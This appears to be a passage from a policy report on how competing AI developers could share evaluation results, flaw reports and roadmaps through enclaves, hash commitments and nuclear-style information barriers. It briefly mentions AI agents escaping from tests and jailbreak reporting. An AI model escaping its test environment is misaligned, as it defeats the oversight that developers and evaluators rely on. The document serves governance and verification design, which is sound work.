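Alder could use an enclave to hide its elicitation method from Birch. Birch would upload its model, Alder would upload the method as hidden test code, and only Birch would receive the result. Birch would learn whether its model can find the flaws, and that a better method exists, but not how the method works. There is no public example of competitors doing this. Running such a test would be harder than asking a model a list of questions, because many copies of the model would have to use software tools inside an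 enclave that blocks most outside contact.

Enclaves can also add up figures from different organisations. *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (Government Digital Service, 2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave combines totals from two sites without showing either site the other's. The system then adds random noise, which helps to hide any single record, and suppresses results below five. AI developers would need far more noise, because each wants to hide its whole total. Suppressing small numbers would hide rare accidents, such as the first two times an agent escapes from a test.

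### Commitments with a date

Anthropic published hashes for the unfixed flaws found by Mythos. These hashes work as dated commitments, and the company has promised to reveal the details of each flaw once it is fixed. A developer making a commitment should add a long random string to its statement before computing the hash. When it later publishes the statement and the string, anyone can recompute the hash and check whether it matches.

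Without the random string, Birch could guess a hashed release date by trying the next 365 dates, as easily as it could guess a short prompt. A 128-bit random string would force it to try about 3 × 10³⁸ strings for each date.

Alder could publish a commitment on the day it wrote to the maintainers, which would make it hard to lie later about when it knew. It could also commit to a danger threshold before a test. Outsiders wouldn't know the threshold, but Alder couldn't quietly raise it after seeing a bad score.

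A commitment doesn't help defenders until the developer reveals the statement behind it. It also proves only that the statement existed by a certain date, not that it was true. A dishonest developer could commit separately to thresholds of 60% and 80%, then reveal whichever suited it. An outside body could prevent this by numbering a developer's commitments and requiring the developer to reveal them all. Even unrevealed commitments can leak information, since a list of 30 hashes suggests that the model found about 30 flaws.

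### Information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of the same problem. They may want proof that an object is a genuine warhead before its owner dismantles it, but a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement and displays only whether the object passes.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two kinds of test. One checks whether an object has agreed properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The other compares the object with a warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile.

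*Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (Kütt, Göttsche and Gläser, 2021) describes a device of the second kind that cost about $700 to build. The operator calibrates it, records the radiation from the trusted object and then presents the unknown object. A light shows whether the two match. In one-minute trials with laboratory sources, the device reliably detected a weak second source that raised the radiation count by about 7%.

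Both sides have to trust the device. The warhead's owner fears that it will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that lets a fake warhead pass. Kütt and Glaser wrote that after thirty years of research no system had satisfied both. They built theirs around an Apple IIe because its 1970s processor has only about 4,200 transistors and its designers could not have planned to cheat a warhead inspection.

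Another method compares warheads without measuring the secret. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) shone neutrons through objects onto detectors that record them as bubbles. Suppose a detector would collect 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the way and 700 behind the trusted warhead. The owner secretly preloads it with the difference, 500 bubbles. An identical warhead adds 700, so the inspector counts about 1,200 and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets more neutrons through might bring the count to 1,300.

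The owner could try to load a detector to suit a fake. To guard against this, the inspector decides at random which of the loaded detectors goes with the trusted warhead. In an example with ten objects, a cheat would escape detection in one round at most 19% of the time, and in two independent rounds about 4% of the time. Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on aluminium and steel cubes rather than warheads. They detected three of four altered arrangements clearly and the fourth less confidently.

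AI developers could use a barrier that showed only whether a model was below an agreed danger threshold. They would have to fix the threshold in advance and limit the number of questions. If Birch could choose a new threshold for each question, it could work out any whole-number score from 0 to 100 with seven yes-or-no answers.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows what to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts can compare with objective standards. AI has no equivalent way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Alder's model might have passed the usual test, which found two flaws, and failed the new one.

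*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic about checking the chips that developers use for very large training runs. It argues that most foreseeable difficulties resemble ones that nuclear inspectors overcame, though it accepts that algorithms and data are harder to track. The two views are compatible because counting chips is much closer to measuring plutonium than to judging what a model might do.

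### When inspection reveals too much

An inspection may reveal too little to reassure a rival, or so much that the rival can exploit it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons, even though doing so would save them all money.

In their model, one state promises not to arm and another checks. Inspections must make secret arming too risky to be worth trying, without revealing so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build its own weapons than to keep the deal.

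Suppose a state can run a secret programme that costs 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a weapon worth 60. Its expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. If anyone finds out, it loses a deal worth 10. Others always discover a finished weapon, and inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability *p*, so the expected loss is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9*p*). The state keeps its promise if *p* is at least about 44%. These numbers are invented and leave out the model's discounting of future gains. If inspections that thorough would also let the inspecting state learn how to win a war, no deal is possible.

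If inspections revealed only cheating, the states in the model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by agreeing to more inspections. The obstacle is that inspections can also reveal other secrets kept in the same place.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's examples. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them. But he also lived in them, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

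A better filter can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections of its own sites. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. This is the best evidence that a filter between rivals can work in practice, although missiles are easier to monitor than AI development because they are large and leave through a gate.

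Applying the theory to AI is an analogy, since Birch would use what it learned to overtake Alder, not to attack it. The trade-off is probably mild for a fact that soon goes out of date, such as a test score. It is worse for training methods, which appear in the records an inspector needs to read. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle inspect everything and report only whether a state is complying. But each side has to believe that the third party will report cheating and keep spies out, and hackers have already probed METR.

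### Matching the design to the information

Developers could decide what to share by grading safety practices by how risky they are to collaborate on. A proposal from early 2024 grades nine practices. It rates background checks, outside audits and risk assessments as low-risk, and recommends publishing such practices where possible. It rates evaluations and techniques for aligning models as riskier, and suggests sharing these in smaller groups.

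These grades are one person's judgement, and some are inconsistent. The proposal lists incident reporting among the safer practices in one place and the riskier ones in another, and does the reverse with information security. The categories are also too broad, since incidents include both jailbreaks and escapes by agents. Grading each report by its contents makes more sense.

Reports of flaws and attacks should go straight to whoever can fix them, with enough detail to do so. Reports of jailbreaks should go to other developers, through the forum or directly. The evidence is strongest for this kind of sharing, because banks and software companies have exchanged such warnings for decades, and a controlled experiment found that detailed reports helped people clean up hacked websites.

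Before a release, competitors rarely need one another's exact evaluation results. An assessor or government tester could examine the model and tell competitors only whether it had crossed an agreed threshold. The developer can publish the scores at launch, when competitors can begin testing the model themselves. AI companies already give outsiders early access to models for testing, but the idea of reporting only a yes or no comes mostly from nuclear inspections.

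Test methods, which can also improve a product, are the hardest to match. A developer could publish them after a delay. About six weeks after the Mythos warning, Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) discussed how to measure that ability. Six weeks would be too long in Alder's case if Birch's current model could find the flaws. Alder could ask an assessor to try the method at Birch straight away, then give Birch the method if the result was bad and Birch couldn't protect its users without it.

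Developers should usually keep their roadmaps from competitors. An assessor can read a developer's plans and report only whether the developer expects its safeguards to be ready before the model that needs them. In a slowdown, a regulator or another third party could hold the schedules. The argument for this relies on precedents from mergers and arms control, because there is no public example of AI developers exchanging roadmaps through such a body.
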